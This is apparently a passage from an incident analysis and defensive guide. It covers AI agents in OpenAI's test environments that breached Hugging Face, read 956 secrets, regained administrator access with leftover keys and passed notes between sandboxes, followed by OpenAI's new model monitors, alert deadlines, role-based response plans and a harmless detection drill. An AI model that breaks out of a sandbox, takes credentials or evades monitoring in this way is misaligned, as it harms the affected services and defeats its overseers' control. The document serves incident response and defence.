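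### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI would probably have made some of the changes anyway. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company was also preparing for Astra, a model with stronger hacking abilities.

OpenAI is adding several independent layers of monitoring. One set of records covers accounts, networks and the control system across its research environments. Extra sensors on the hosts look for programs gaining rights they shouldn't have. OpenAI is also adding tripwires and automated tests that regularly try to get past the controls. Independence matters because the secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them, but an attacker with such credentials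 might be able to interfere with the tool.

Developers can also monitor the models themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors examine a model's internal activity for every token it produces. They pass anything worrying to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. The system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI now requires it for all tool-using training and testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident.

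OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something. For the most serious alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If both targets are met, at most an hour passes between the finding and the pause. That hour doesn't include the time the system takes to find something, which was the longest delay in July.

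If the rule for the most serious alerts had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, the tests would have stopped by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. But that alert came from the security monitoring tool, and OpenAI describes the rule for the system that watches its models. The rule should apply to alerts from both systems.

OpenAI says responders are "expected" to pause, which is less strict than "required", the word used in SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. Under the weaker wording, a tired engineer might have to decide alone whether to stop an expensive run. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. It is also building tools to stop every run of a given test or type of agent at once, so that responders don't have to find them one by one.

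OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team "more than a day before" the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been at least nine days before the alert on 19 July. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, but OpenAI is judging its own system in hindsight. During its investigation, OpenAI used what it had learned about the incident to improve its monitoring for this type of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, it would catch this incident more easily than a new one. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's response or planned repairs, and METR didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report. The alert on 27 June also showed that paging someone doesn't guarantee a good decision.

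### A response plan for each role

Most organisations have fewer people than OpenAI and can't work out a procedure during an incident, so they should agree in advance on a short plan that covers four steps.

| | Platform builder | Developer | Security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Pause the sandbox and cut its host off from the others | Stop the agent and disconnect the computer | Block the agent's network access and pause similar runs |
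| Preserve evidence | Copy the sandbox's disk and memory, and save the logs of shared services | Keep the session record and a copy of the project | Save logs from the agent, the proxy and any cloud accounts |
| Revoke credentials | Cancel everything the sandbox or an exposed host could read | Use another device to cancel every key the agent could read | Cancel the user's tokens and check where they have been used |
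| Notify | Tenants who shared the host or an affected service | The employer, if there is one, and the owners of affected services | Managers, the vendor and affected outside organisations |

The plan should name a responder who can stop an agent without permission from the person running it. The responder will sometimes stop harmless work, and managers should accept this in advance. A developer who loses an afternoon to a false alarm has a fair complaint, but a responder who expects to be blamed for it will hesitate next time.

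Pausing a suspicious sandbox is better than deleting it, because deletion destroys the evidence. Many hosted sandboxes delete themselves when a session ends, so a platform builder needs a way to keep a suspicious one. Evidence can also disappear before responders arrive. According to OpenAI's timeline, someone or something cleaned up the containers and storage created by its agents at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the tests.

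Responders should cancel every credential the agent could have read, even if the logs show no sign of use, and replace any exposed signing key. On 19 July a different model regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left in the mirror, so removing the 22 administrator accounts that models had created would not have been enough.

A platform builder can warn tenants before it finishes investigating. Hugging Face published its first statement within days, saying what it had found and what it was still checking. It promised to contact affected parties directly and advised all users to replace their access tokens. Tenants can act on that advice immediately, and waiting for certainty would have given anyone with a stolen token more time to use it.

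### A harmless test

A security team can test detection and response in an afternoon, without attacking anything, by using a marker file that contains no real data and a web address that the company owns but has left off the allowlist.

1. Add a rule that forbids the agent to read the marker file. Without it, reading the file might not be a violation at all.
2. Tell one manager about the test, but not the people who handle alerts.
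3. Ask the agent to open the file with a shell command and note the time. Then ask it to connect to the address.
4. Confirm that the sandbox blocked both, then wait to see who gets in touch.
5. Ask that person which user, project and sandbox caused the alert, and have them stop the agent.

The team should write down how long each step took. If nobody has noticed after a day, it should look for the two events in the logs. If they are there, the sandbox recorded the violation but no alert reached a person, and a new alert rule may be enough to fix that. If the logs contain nothing, the team needs a better source of records before any alert rule can help.

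A developer working alone can run the same test and check whether a message appears on the screen. A platform builder should run it from a test tenant's sandbox and also have two test sandboxes try to exchange a harmless note through each shared service. OpenAI's agents exchanged notes this way for weeks before anyone treated it as a serious problem.

Passing the test shows that the organisation can notice a blocked action. To test whether it also notices permitted ones, the team can plant a fake password that triggers an alert when used, and have a colleague try to log in with it. The team should also repeat both tests on a Sunday morning.
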